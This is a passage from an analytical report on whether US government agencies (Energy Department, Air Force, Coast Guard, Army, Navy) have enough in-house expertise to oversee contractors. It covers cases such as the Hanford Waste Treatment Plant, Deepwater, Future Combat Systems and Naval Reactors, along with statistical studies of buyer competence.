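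### Contractors that report on themselves

The department expects many of its cleanup contractors to look for their own problems, rank them by seriousness, fix them and report them, using procedures it calls a contractor assurance system. Federal staff use the results to decide what to inspect. An office with 29 contractor employees for each federal employee probably needs such a system, but it also needs to know when to trust the reports.

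In its 2026 audit of three sites, GAO found that officials at Hanford and Idaho had declared their contractors' systems effective without defining "effective". At Hanford, the contractor's own reviewers had sampled 33 of its most serious problems and found that staff had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. In 2024, another office of the department examined about 4,000 problems at nine sites and concluded that contractors had mishandled a quarter of them. Four contractors had classified hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as suggestions or optional improvements.

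At Idaho, 15 incidents in eight months put workers at risk of too much radiation. Some workers had not worn the badges that measure their dose. An Idaho official told GAO that the contractor's system could be seen as a success because it eventually revealed the pattern, or as a failure because it took 15 incidents to do so. Officials at headquarters did not know about the pattern, although the field office said it had sent them a report. Headquarters had not carried out its scheduled reviews of the field offices since 2020. It had been lending people to field offices that were short of staff and expertise.

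Self-reporting has some value. Contractors found several of these faults themselves, and at Los Alamos the contractor's managers commissioned a review that described staff as reluctant to record problems and under pressure to rank them as minor. But such reviews were separate from the routine reports that federal staff rely on. If managers play down problems in those reports, an official needs to know the work well enough to notice what is missing.

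### The Hanford Waste Treatment Plant

Hanford produced nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for US nuclear weapons. About 56 million gallons (210 million litres) of radioactive waste remain in its underground tanks. The department plans to melt much of this waste into glass, which holds the radioactive material in place. In the original design of the Waste Treatment Plant, a pretreatment building separates the waste into a small, highly radioactive part and a much larger, less radioactive part. Each part then goes to a separate building to be turned into glass.

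The department first tried to buy waste treatment at a fixed price. In 1998 it signed a contract under which BNFL, a British nuclear company, would finance and build a plant and charge for treating the waste. In 2000 BNFL's price rose from $6.9 billion to more than $15 billion, and the department ended the contract. That December it hired Bechtel to design, build and start up a plant by 2011 for about $4.3 billion, and agreed to reimburse Bechtel's costs.

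Bechtel began major construction in 2002, long before it had finished the design. The department accepted this to save time because it had agreed to legal deadlines with the state. Building while designing can work for familiar kinds of building, but it is risky for a nuclear plant because the faulty part may already be built when an error is found. Guidelines in the civilian nuclear industry call for a design to be at least 90 percent complete before construction starts. In 2012 the plant was more than 55 percent built, but its design was only about 80 percent complete.

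The best-known dispute was over how to mix the waste. Some tanks in the pretreatment building would be in sealed rooms that nobody could enter during the plant's planned 40-year life, so Bechtel chose pulse-jet mixers, which have no moving parts inside the tank. Each mixer is a tube that sucks up liquid and shoots it back out to stir the rest. If the jets are too weak, heavy particles settle at the bottom. Enough settled plutonium could start a nuclear chain reaction, and sludge can trap hydrogen that may burn or explode.

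Outside specialists who reviewed the design in 2006 listed inadequate mixing among its main problems. Part of Bechtel's fee depended on closing the mixing issue by the end of June 2010. Walter Tamosaitis, a research manager at URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor, objected that the problem was not solved. Days after the deadline he lost his post on the project. He took his concerns to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that can give the department recommendations but not orders. URS denied retaliating against him and later settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million.

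In December 2010 the board recommended that the department test the mixers at large scale. Six months later it concluded that managers at the department and its contractors had discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

The department's own engineers saw serious faults too. In August 2012 Gary Brunson, who headed its engineering staff for the plant, listed 34 cases in which he considered Bechtel's designs or advice wrong, unsafe or needlessly expensive. He recommended that the department take away Bechtel's authority over the design, but Bechtel kept it.

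The department employed people who could find mistakes in a design. It was much less able to independently settle a dispute about mixing, because that took large experiments, and contractors ran the laboratories and test sites. Some of its decisions also wasted the knowledge it had. In 2012, federal auditors found that the department had paid Bechtel for resolving technical issues that were still open.

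Bechtel's quality controls were also a problem. In 2016 Bechtel and AECOM, which had bought URS, agreed to pay $125 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that included charging for materials and work below nuclear quality standards. Brunson and Tamosaitis were among those who brought the case, so the government learned of at least some of these claims from insiders rather than through routine inspection. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management* (2019) reported that Bechtel had not completed all its corrective measures six years after major quality problems came to light, and that some problems were recurring.

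The department stopped work on the most troubled parts of the plant in 2012. A year later it proposed that the less radioactive waste bypass the pretreatment building. Equipment beside the tanks would remove the radioactive caesium, and the remaining liquid would go straight to the glass-making building. Redirecting work is one of a smart buyer's three tasks, but the department did this more than ten years into the contract.

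Bechtel began making glass from this waste in October 2025, 14 years after the whole plant was due to be finished. It had treated more than 100,000 gallons by May 2026, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026). That is about 0.2 percent of the waste in the tanks.

The department's latest estimate for the plant is $18.5 billion, more than four times the original figure (Barber, 2026, *Latest Hanford WTP cost estimate $18.5B, not counting HLW*). This excludes the facilities for the most radioactive waste. GAO reported in 2024 that finishing the buildings that would pretreat that waste and turn it into glass could cost about $20 billion. The two estimates may overlap, so we cannot simply add them.

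Under its agreement with the state, the department is due to start treating the most radioactive waste by 2033. It resumed construction of the treatment building in 2022 and has since spent more than $200 million on it. But GAO found that the department had not fully addressed the technical problems that stopped work in 2012. When the department compared alternatives in 2023, it considered only those that used the same building.

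### On the high-risk list since 1990

GAO keeps a list of federal activities that are especially vulnerable to waste or mismanagement. The department's contract management has been on it since the first edition in 1990. To leave the list, an agency needs committed leaders, enough people and resources, a plan of action, a way to monitor its progress, and results.

In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science, which pays for particle accelerators and other research facilities, from its high-risk list. In 2013 it removed projects under $750 million at the other two large offices, the cleanup office and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons. It kept those two offices' contracts and larger projects on the list.

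In 2019 GAO rated the department "not met" on staffing and resources, the only one of five criteria to get that rating. A review of the nuclear weapons agency had found critical shortages of people to oversee its uranium and plutonium work. The government's personnel office thought the agency needed more staff than Congress allowed it to employ. GAO later found that most offices it reviewed had not studied skill gaps among the people who handle their contracts, so the department could not be sure what expertise it lacked.

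Some of the improvement came from better cost estimates. The nuclear weapons agency expanded its ability to estimate costs, compare alternatives and oversee large projects. For example, the department revised its cost estimate for a plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. The new estimate was $17.2 billion, and GAO judged it reliable. It contributed to the department's decision to cancel the plant in October 2018, 11 years after construction began, in favour of a method that might cost less.

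The cleanup office improved more slowly, but in February 2025 GAO said it was "close to removal" from the list, with workforce capacity its one remaining weakness, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO 2025 high risk update cites progress for DOE nuclear cleanup* (2025). Then 409 of the office's staff left in a single fiscal year, most through the Trump administration's paid resignation offer. The table shows what GAO found at the end of that year in three of the occupations that matter most for judging contractors' work.

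| Occupation | Federal staff in post | Vacancies | Vacancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering | 174 | 179 | 51% |
| Nuclear engineering | 19 | 23 | 55% |
| General physical science | 117 | 51 | 30% |

The office had 19 nuclear engineers for 15 contaminated sites. Rebuilding the staff will take a long time, because the people who direct certain projects at Hanford can need up to ten years to qualify. In the meantime, Cary reports, the office has hired support contractors and shifted some tasks to the companies that run the sites.

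The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal year 2026 but is reconsidering how many staff it needs. The vacancy rates assume a full staff of 1,515. Nuclear News reports a proposed staffing level of 950, which would reduce the overall vacancy rate to about 10 percent even if the office hired no one.

### Other explanations for the overruns

GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) examined the cleanup office's staff shortages, which assessments by the department and others had linked to delays, overruns and accidents. According to Government Executive (2024), one project at a laboratory in Tennessee lacked staff with the necessary technical expertise, and its cost rose by more than $100 million. These links are plausible, but we can't tell from them how much of an overrun came from missing staff, because several other causes also contributed.

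Cost-reimbursement contracts are an obvious explanation for the overruns, since the government generally pays the extra cost and the contractor has less reason to avoid it. But the department had already tried a fixed-price contract at Hanford, and BNFL more than doubled its price before building anything. BNFL's price included the cost of borrowing and Bechtel's did not, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the episode suggests that nobody knew in 2000 what the plant would cost, and that changing the type of contract could not have fixed that.

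The task was also new and difficult. In 2022 the department estimated that finishing all of Hanford would cost between $300 billion and $641 billion, according to Nuclear News' *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion*. It attributes the wide range to technical complexity and uncertainty. Hanford's waste is unusually varied, although a plant in South Carolina has been turning highly radioactive waste into glass since 1996. The difficulty largely explains why the first estimate was wrong, but not why the department let construction run so far ahead of the design or paid for solutions that did not yet exist.

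Unstable budgets can delay work and raise its cost, but a lack of money does not explain Hanford's recent troubles well. Beaver (2026) reports that Hanford's budget for fiscal year 2026 was a record $3.35 billion, nearly 12 percent more than in each of the previous two years, which had also set records. Unstable leadership may have done more harm. In about two decades, the cleanup office had five confirmed heads and ten acting heads or senior advisers.

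Agreements with regulators also limit the department's choices. GAO estimates that mixing Hanford's remaining low-activity waste into grout, a cement-like material, could save up to $210 billion compared with current plans. The department cannot make this change on its own, because it manages the waste under stricter rules and has made commitments to the state. But what the department agrees to depends partly on its competence as a buyer. In 2026 GAO recommended that it bring in independent experts before agreeing on a solution with regulators, so that it knows its options while it can still choose among them.

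The Office of Science is the best comparison because it shares several of these handicaps. It uses contractors to run its laboratories, reimburses their costs, builds machines nobody has built before and depends on annual budgets. Yet it left the high-risk list in 2009. It completed the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee in 2006, on schedule and within its $1.4 billion budget.

The office regularly sends panels of specialists from other laboratories to examine its large projects. Most panel members work for contractors, but usually not for the one under review. A small federal staff chooses the members, decides what they should examine and acts on what they find. This suggests that a buyer can get much of its expertise from outside if it has enough of its own to use the advice well.

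The comparison is limited because an accelerator is easier to specify than a plant for waste whose composition is partly unknown, and mistakes are less dangerous. The scientists who will use the accelerator also have strong reasons to say early on if it will not do what they need, while the glass made from Hanford's waste has no such users.

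## Defense programmes that handed management to industry

The Energy Department's Office of Science calls in outside specialists to review a project and then decides for itself what to do. In 1954 the US Air Force went much further and hired a new company to direct the engineering of its intercontinental missiles, because it had too few engineers of its own who could do the job.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Atlas missile

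The aircraft company Convair had been developing the Atlas missile since 1951. In February 1954 a committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that the project needed radical reorganisation. The committee wanted an unusually able group of scientists and engineers to take charge, and thought senior officials might have to draft them from universities, companies and government.

The Air Force found its group at the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, which two engineers had started only months earlier. Ramo (1999), one of the founders, recalled in *NASA Oral History* that they had planned to sell semiconductors and computers, but the Secretary of the Air Force called them in during the company's first week.

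That summer von Neumann's advisers argued that no aircraft company had the scientific depth to run the whole project. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, said Ramo-Wooldridge could either be a small advisory staff, with an aircraft company in charge, or take charge itself and grow as large as the work required. The Air Force chose the second option in September.

The Air Force signed separate contracts with the companies that made the engines, guidance and other parts, and Ramo-Wooldridge told them what to change and made sure the parts would fit together. The Air Force kept policy, contract administration and overall control. Ramo-Wooldridge gave technical advice when the Air Force chose suppliers but had no vote in the final decision, according to Air Force/Space Digest (1964). The Air Force also barred the company from making the missile or any part of it, so that the company would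 have nothing to gain from recommending one design over another.

Six years later, the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960) judged that the arrangement had worked "extremely well" in both quality and speed. Its members included executives of Hughes Aircraft and Bendix, whose companies might have wanted some of this work, so their praise carries some weight. But the committee found that the Air Force, though it had improved, still could not direct such a programme without hired experts. It expected the Air Force to need outside help with planning, initial design, judging proposals and monitoring progress, which is most of what a smart buyer does.

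The Army built a similar missile at the same time with more of its own expertise. Its Jupiter came from the agency where Wernher von Braun's team worked before moving to NASA, while Ramo-Wooldridge was technical director for the Air Force's Thor. GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) reported that the Army tested every assembled Jupiter on the ground before flying it and got better results in flight. The Air Force first tried to fly a Thor 16 months before it ground-tested an assembled one. When a faulty pump caused failures, the Army stopped flights until it had a solution, while the Air Force kept flying.

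This comparison favours the buyer with more in-house expertise, but a lack of knowledge does not explain Thor's failures very well. Ramo-Wooldridge had itself stressed ground tests. The test stands were ten months late, partly because the Air Force and Douglas Aircraft spent so long negotiating over who would pay for them. The Air Force had also moved the flights forward by seven months. It was taking risks for speed, and it began deploying Thor in Britain in September 1958, before the Army's missile reached any ally. The Air Force withheld many records from the auditors, so they may have missed good reasons for some of its decisions.

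### The Aerospace Corporation and other FFRDCs

Ramo-Wooldridge's success created a conflict of interest. Other contractors had to show the company their designs and problems, and they worried that it would use what it learned to compete with them. In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with a manufacturer to become TRW, and its missile staff worked in a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories. The Air Force could bar the subsidiary from building one missile, but no profit-making company could afford to give up hardware entirely or for long, as the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Report of the Special Study Group on Federal Contract Research Centers* (1971) explains.

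After criticism from Congress, the Air Force set up the non-profit Aerospace Corporation in June 1960 to advise it on missiles and space systems. By the end of the year the corporation had more than 1,700 employees, about a third of them scientists and engineers, and many had come from Space Technology Laboratories (Astronautics Now).

The US government now calls Aerospace a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run, publicly financed research body that meets a long-term need better than the government's own staff or ordinary contractors can. An FFRDC has unusual access to government and company secrets. In return, it must be free of conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts.

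These centers grew out of Second World War laboratories. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) counts more than 70 that worked for the Pentagon at some time before 1991, peaking at 43 in 1972. In February 2026, the Pentagon had 10 of the government's 41 centers, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). Twenty-six of the 41 are laboratories, 10 produce studies and advice, and 5, including Aerospace, help to engineer large systems. Together they spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

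Aerospace had no contract with the companies it was supposed to guide, so the Air Force's contracts with them required them to attend Aerospace's meetings, answer its questions and accept its technical direction. *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*, by Jensen, then Aerospace's general counsel, describes this arrangement in the 1960s. If Aerospace's advice would change what a company had to deliver under its contract, the Air Force and Aerospace issued a numbered directive, because only a government official could commit the government to pay. A company could label information as secret, and Aerospace promised to protect it as carefully as its own, but would hand it to the government if required.

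The government used such centers partly because it could not pay its own scientists enough. The pay gap caused resentment because people on different salaries sometimes worked side by side on the same project. The Office of Technology Assessment adds, as another reason for using the centers, that a government engineer may find it awkward to criticise equipment that a superior ordered.

An FFRDC reduces the conflict of interest, but the agency still needs in-house experts. Gallo notes that before an agency can establish a center, it must have the expertise to review the center's performance. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) found that some missions were so broad that the centers might perform inherently governmental functions. The Pentagon had few ways to check that their advice was objective.

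That August, the contractor SAIC announced a plan to merge with Aerospace. Washington Technology (1997) reported that Pentagon officials blocked the merger because they judged it to be against the national interest. Six years later, the Army hired SAIC to help run its largest programme.

### Half the buyers, almost as much to buy

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon and Congress cut the staff who handled defense purchases. A 2000 report by the Pentagon's inspector general compared the size of this staff with its workload.

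| | Fiscal year 1990 | Fiscal year 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in acquisition organisations | 460,516 | 230,556 | −50% |
| Value of purchases | $144.7 billion | $139.8 billion | −3% |
| Number of purchasing actions | 13.2 million | 14.8 million | +12% |

The Pentagon had expected simpler rules and better computers to make up for some of the lost staff. But managers told the inspector general that they were reviewing purchases less thoroughly, and that some offices were paying more for hired technical support than their own engineers had cost. The staffing figures cover everyone in these organisations, so they don't show how many engineers the Pentagon lost.

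The remaining staff paid too little attention to what happened after a contract was signed. According to Government Executive's *Putting Contracting at the Core* (2001), the purchasing reforms of the 1990s had improved supplier selection and contract terms but had neglected supervision, which often fell to junior specialists.

The Air Force applied the new thinking to satellites in the mid-1990s, when it began giving contractors "total system performance responsibility". It told them what a system should achieve, let them decide how to achieve it, and checked their work much less. It bought a new set of missile-warning satellites this way in 1996. The first large satellite reached orbit in 2011, about nine years late, and the programme's cost rose from about $4 billion to more than $18 billion.

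In 2003 an expert panel under Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta, concluded that the policy had pushed government managers aside and that the government's ability to run space programmes had badly eroded. Aerospace existed throughout this period, but the Air Force had given up much of the control that its advisers had helped it exercise.

### Deepwater and the patrol boats that buckled

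Some agencies went further and hired a lead systems integrator, a company that designs a whole programme and also chooses and manages the other suppliers. The US Coast Guard did this in June 2002 with Deepwater, a plan to replace its ageing ships, aircraft and communications at an estimated cost of $17 billion. The Coast Guard belonged to the Transportation Department, not the Pentagon, and had never managed a programme this large.

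Deepwater's integrator was Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The two companies could give much of the work to themselves, whereas Ramo-Wooldridge could not build any part of Atlas. GAO warned in 2004 that the Coast Guard's oversight teams were short of staff and training, and that the agency had no good way to judge the integrator's performance.

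In one early project, Bollinger Shipyards in Louisiana lengthened patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet to make room for a stern ramp that could launch a small boat. A longer hull bends more in waves, so it needs to be stiffer. Naval architects at the Coast Guard's own engineering centre doubted the lengthened hull would be strong enough and suggested asking the Navy's ship-structures laboratory, which had seen similar trouble with lengthened Navy boats. The programme did not take up the suggestion.

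The contract let the integrator certify for itself that the boats met the requirements. The government later alleged in court that Bollinger had promised an independent check of the hull's strength by the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that sets standards for ships, but never submitted the calculation. The strength figure Bollinger gave the Coast Guard was about twice the true one.

In September 2004 the hull of the first converted boat, the *Matagorda*, buckled while the boat was sailing to avoid a hurricane. Reinforcement did not solve the problem, and the Coast Guard took all eight converted boats out of service in November 2006. It had planned to convert 49. The eight had cost almost $100 million, and Bollinger settled the government's lawsuit in 2015 for $8.5 million. A penalty this small and this late is unlikely to deter a supplier from cutting corners.

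The programme failed at evaluation. The Coast Guard knew what it wanted, and its engineers suspected it wouldn't get that, but they could only advise. Likewise, in 2004 the Coast Guard's chief engineer warned that the structure of the programme's largest ship, the National Security Cutter, might not last the planned 30 years, but managers let construction go ahead. More engineers would have made little difference unless the Coast Guard had also given them the power to reject a design.

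The Coast Guard took back control in 2007. Its commandant, Thad Allen, said it had relied too heavily on contractors for work that belonged to the government. The Coast Guard created a single directorate for major purchases, made its chief engineer the authority on technical standards, and let the integrator's contract end in 2011.

For its next patrol boat, the Coast Guard held its own competition and required a design based on a vessel already in service. Bollinger won, and has delivered more than 50 boats since the first entered service in 2012. The engines had problems at first, but Bollinger had to pay for tens of millions of dollars of repairs under the contract's warranty. The yard did much better work once the Coast Guard had become a better buyer, although copying a proven boat is also easier than lengthening an old one.

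The Coast Guard's new system has not prevented later failures. The service managed the purchase of its Offshore Patrol Cutter itself, and chose Eastern Shipbuilding in 2016. Construction began before the design was stable, the same mistake as at Hanford, and the ships fell years behind schedule. In 2025 the government cancelled two of the four ships that Eastern was building.

### Future Combat Systems

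The US Army's Future Combat Systems was a much larger programme that also relied on a lead systems integrator. In October 1999 the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, called for a force that could land a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. In response, the Army planned a family of light armoured vehicles, robots, drones and sensors, with a wireless network that was meant to let crews see the enemy early enough to manage with thinner armour.

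In 2002 the Army hired Boeing and SAIC to run the programme. Army leaders told GAO that they did not have the people or the expertise to integrate so many systems themselves. The two companies helped the Army turn its broad aims into detailed requirements and chose and managed the suppliers. GAO reported in 2007 that this close partnership let the Army see decisions it usually would not, but could also make it harder for officials to hold the companies to account. The Army also planned to give Boeing and SAIC the contract for early production, which would have given them a direct interest in the programme reaching that stage.

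The requirements were the main problem. The Army wanted vehicles light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft, about 19 tons, but as likely to survive in battle as a 70-ton tank. Nobody knew how to build such a vehicle, and as engineers added armour, the design grew to almost 30 tons, too heavy for the C-130. The software estimate rose from 34 million lines of code to 95 million. In 2008, five years into development, GAO found that only 2 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were as mature as they should have been at the start.

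The Army's estimate of the total cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion, and the Pentagon's independent cost analysts thought it could exceed $200 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon ended the whole programme that June, after the Army had spent about $18 billion. Gates said the vehicles did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also disliked the contract's fees, which gave the government little leverage over the companies.

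The Army specified the programme poorly and was then slow to redirect it. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers by 2004, but the Army kept to the original idea for another five years. An integrator that earns fees from the existing plan has little reason to suggest a different one.

It is less clear that the Army would have done better with more engineers. The idea behind the programme came from the Army's own generals, not from Boeing. After the cancellation, the Army ran the next attempt, the Ground Combat Vehicle, without an integrator. The vehicle's weight and cost also grew, and the Army cancelled it in 2014.

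### Congress restricts integrators and the Pentagon rehires

Congress responded to both programmes by restricting private integrators. A 2006 law barred the lead systems integrator on a major defense programme from having a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of it, with some exceptions. The Air Force had imposed much the same ban on Ramo-Wooldridge in 1954. A January 2008 law barred the Pentagon, starting in October 2010, from giving lead integrator work on a major system to any company not already doing it. In 2010 Congress largely prohibited the Coast Guard from using private integrators and required independent certification of most new cutters.

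The laws define an integrator narrowly, as a main contractor that is not expected to do a substantial part of the work itself, or one hired mainly to help officials with tasks close to those reserved for government. A company that builds much of a fighter aircraft and manages the suppliers of the rest is therefore not an integrator, though the gap between its knowledge and its customer's may be just as large as an integrator's.

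Congress also created a fund in 2008 to hire and train acquisition staff. In 2009 Gates announced that the Pentagon would add 20,000 people by 2015, about half of them by turning contractors' jobs into government ones. The workforce grew from about 126,000 in September 2008 to about 153,000 in March 2015. These figures use a narrower count than the table above, so the two series cannot be joined. GAO found that growth in engineering and contracting, two of the Pentagon's priority fields, had fallen short of the Pentagon's targets.

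Cost growth also slowed over the same period. The Pentagon calculated that annual cost growth on its major contracts, averaged over five years, fell from 9.1 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, the lowest in 30 years. New staff may have contributed, but the Pentagon had also cancelled several of its worst programmes, started fewer ambitious ones and tightened its reviews of costs. We can't tell from a single national trend how much each of these changes contributed.

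### Naval Reactors

While the Air Force was hiring Ramo-Wooldridge, a Navy office under Captain Hyman Rickover was building the first nuclear submarine. Westinghouse and General Electric ran the laboratories that designed the reactors, and private yards built many of the submarines, but the office, now called Naval Reactors, made the important technical decisions itself.

Rickover studied reactors at Oak Ridge in 1946 and took over the programme in 1949. Few engineers then knew anything about nuclear power, so he sent officers to a new course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and helped to start a reactor school at Oak Ridge. His Washington headquarters eventually employed several hundred people, mostly engineers, each responsible for a part such as pumps or fuel. He chose them himself in interviews that became notorious.

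He also kept his own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main suppliers. They reported directly to him, and he discouraged them from befriending the people they watched. Each day he read carbon copies of every letter his headquarters staff typed. These practices made it difficult for a supplier to hide a problem from him for long.

Naval Reactors built the submarine *Nautilus* while it was still developing the reactor, a practice that did so much damage at Hanford. But it first built a full-size reactor inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert, so engineers could find faults on land and correct them in the ship. That reactor ran at full power in June 1953, and the *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

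The office could also change its choice of reactor. General Electric had designed a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for the second submarine, the *Seawolf*. When the reactor leaked in tests, Rickover decided to replace it with the water-cooled type, although the submarine was about to enter service. He could compare the two designs because his office had paid for both.

The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident in thousands of reactor-years of operation. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*. Investigators did not blame a reactor failure for either loss, though on the *Thresher* the reactor had probably shut down and the crew could not restart it in time. In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* cited Naval Reactors as a model for NASA, alongside the Aerospace Corporation's independent checks of rocket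 launches.

Several conditions behind this record are hard to reproduce. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could often approve his own requests. He had strong support in Congress, which pressed the Navy to promote him in 1953 when the Navy would rather have retired him. He stayed for 33 years. His successors since 1982 have had eight-year appointments, whereas GAO found in 2007 that the managers of other major defense programmes had lasted an average of 17 months. His office also worked on one kind of machine, improved it gradually and could count on steady orders.

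Staffing is also a limit. The Navy's Polaris missile programme, which began in 1955, also had strong engineers of its own. According to the Pentagon's 1971 study, no service could match that staffing without crippling many of its other projects. A government that concentrates its best people on a few programmes has to run the others without them.

The most direct attempt to transfer Rickover's approach was at the Energy Department. James Watkins, an admiral who had served under Rickover, became energy secretary in 1989 and sent teams of inspectors to the nuclear weapons sites. They found many hazards, but GAO never removed all of the department's contract management from its high-risk list. Watkins had four years to oversee many old and very different plants, while Rickover had spent three decades on one technology.

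There is also a case against such close control. The Defense Science Board (1962), which advised the Pentagon on research, shared the Bell Report's worry about contracting out, but it feared that officials would start telling contractors exactly what to do and so shut out much of the country's inventive talent. Rickover did give contractors such orders, and he got reliable reactors of a kind he already understood. The same method might have worked badly for an invention the government's own engineers would not have thought of.

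Technical mastery did not give Rickover control over prices either. By the 1970s only two private yards were building nuclear submarines, and one of them, General Dynamics' Electric Boat, demanded more than $500 million extra for a series of submarines. Rickover thought the claims were fraudulent, but the Navy needed the submarines and settled in 1978. Long tenure builds an official's knowledge, but it also gives suppliers more time to win that official's favour. In 1985 the secretary of the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics.

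### When the Pentagon had plenty of experts

The Navy's A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, is a good test of whether the Pentagon's loss of staff in the 1990s was the main cause of bad programmes. The Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it in 1988, when the acquisition workforce was about twice as large as it would be a decade later. The Navy's aviation command had designed, tested and bought aircraft for generations.

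By 1990 the aircraft was far too heavy, at least a year late and well over its price. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, cancelled it in January 1991, after the Navy had paid the companies more than $2.6 billion. An internal Navy inquiry found that a government analyst had used the companies' data to forecast a large overrun. The programme's managers had preferred a more hopeful figure, and Cheney had told Congress in April 1990 that the programme was in good shape. Because of strict secrecy, few other experts could see the data and object.

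The Army's record over a longer period is no better. A review it commissioned in 2010 counted 22 major programmes cancelled since 1990, and found that the Army had spent more than $1 billion a year since 1996 on programmes it later ended. The cancellations began when the Army still had most of its Cold War staff. Some were sensible decisions to stop buying weapons designed for a war with the Soviet Union, so not all of that money is evidence of poor buying.

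These cases are evidence against the claim that in-house experts are enough, but they give less reason to think a buyer can do without them. The Navy knew about the A-12's overrun early because it employed someone who could read the companies' figures, and it could have saved money by acting on her forecast. At the Coast Guard, government engineers also warned about the patrol boats. In both cases, managers did not use the work their staff had done.

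The Pentagon has since begun to cut again. In February 2025 it announced that it would reduce its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent, mainly by freezing recruitment and paying people to leave. That May, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut staff from 94 to 46 at the office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and ended its contracts for outside support. The Pentagon said that the office duplicated the services' own tests and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still have many more testers than the office, but they want their weapons to pass. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not want to depend on the services' judgement alone.

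## Statistical studies of buyer competence

Historians have mostly studied programmes at NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon that went unusually badly or, like Naval Reactors, unusually well. Economists have instead studied large numbers of ordinary contracts to see whether competent buyers generally get better results.

Buyer competence is difficult to study mainly because agencies do not assign work at random. If an agency gives its best people the hardest projects, those projects may still run late, and a simple comparison would suggest that competence causes delay. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing nearly identical purchases or by using staff changes unrelated to the projects, such as deaths.

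### Supplies, services and roads

The largest study, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), covers 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi compared the prices different buyers paid for narrowly defined items, so that officials who bought difficult things would not look incompetent. They attribute 39 percent of the variation in price to the individual officials and organisations that did the buying. The buyers who paid less also scored higher on the quality of their spending, so they were not saving money by accepting worse results.

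An earlier version of the study, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2018), put the share at 60 percent, so the figure seems to depend a good deal on the method. The study also shows only that some buyers do much better than others, not what the better ones know.

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied US federal contracts for services and construction work. It measured each bureau's competence from its employees' answers to a staff survey. To isolate the effect of competence, it used changes in competence that followed the deaths of certain employees, since the contracts could not have caused those changes. More competent bureaus had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. An earlier version (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018) estimated that if every bureau had been as competent as NASA, which scored in about the top 10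 percent, the government would have avoided 7.2 million days of delay and $13.5 billion in renegotiated prices between 2010 and 2015.

Cooperation within the office seemed to matter most, and it is distinct from both engineering knowledge and contracting skill. A death can also slow an office for other reasons, such as grief or extra work for the remaining staff, which weakens the evidence. NASA scored high, but the Starliner contract it signed during these years still turned out badly.

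*Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) compares road project costs with survey answers from state transport officials and the contractors who build roads for them. It finds that the capacity of the state's transport department and the amount of competition for its contracts matter most. According to ISCouncil's *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs w/ Cailin Slattery* (2025), one more transport employee per 1,000 residents is associated with 26 percent lower project costs. Construction Briefing's *Why contractor consolidation and public cutbacks drive up US road build costs* reports that each change to work already in progress was associated with an extra $25,000 per mile. These are correlations, and states with well-staffed departments may differ in other ways that make roads cheaper.

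Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, also studied California, where they could link about 1,700 highway projects to the government engineers in charge. They used pay to estimate each engineer's quality. Because job title and year explain more than 80 percent of the differences in pay, and raises reflect experience and performance, they treated the remaining differences as a sign of quality. They compared projects of similar type and length in the same county and on the same route.

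Replacing a project head at the 25th percentile of quality with one at the 75th was associated with a 14 percent lower cost, or $384,000 on the median project. The effect was larger where few companies competed for the work, which is consistent with the smart-buyer argument. The quality of the engineer who supervised construction had no clear effect on total cost, though better engineers did reduce overruns. By the time construction starts, the project head has usually settled most of what determines the price.

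This result would be misleading if California gave its better engineers the easier projects. Liscow and colleagues say that the way the state assigns engineers suggests it gives them the harder ones, in which case the true effect could be larger. A more serious problem is that unexplained pay is an indirect measure of engineers' quality and may mostly reflect seniority.

They also looked at retirements in the state's 12 highway districts. When an additional 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects starting that year rose by 4.3 percent, and the projects took about 12 days longer. The median cost rose by only 2.3 percent, which could be due to chance. A retirement takes away an engineer's experience and also leaves the district with one fewer engineer, so we can't tell which loss mattered more.

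### Research contracts

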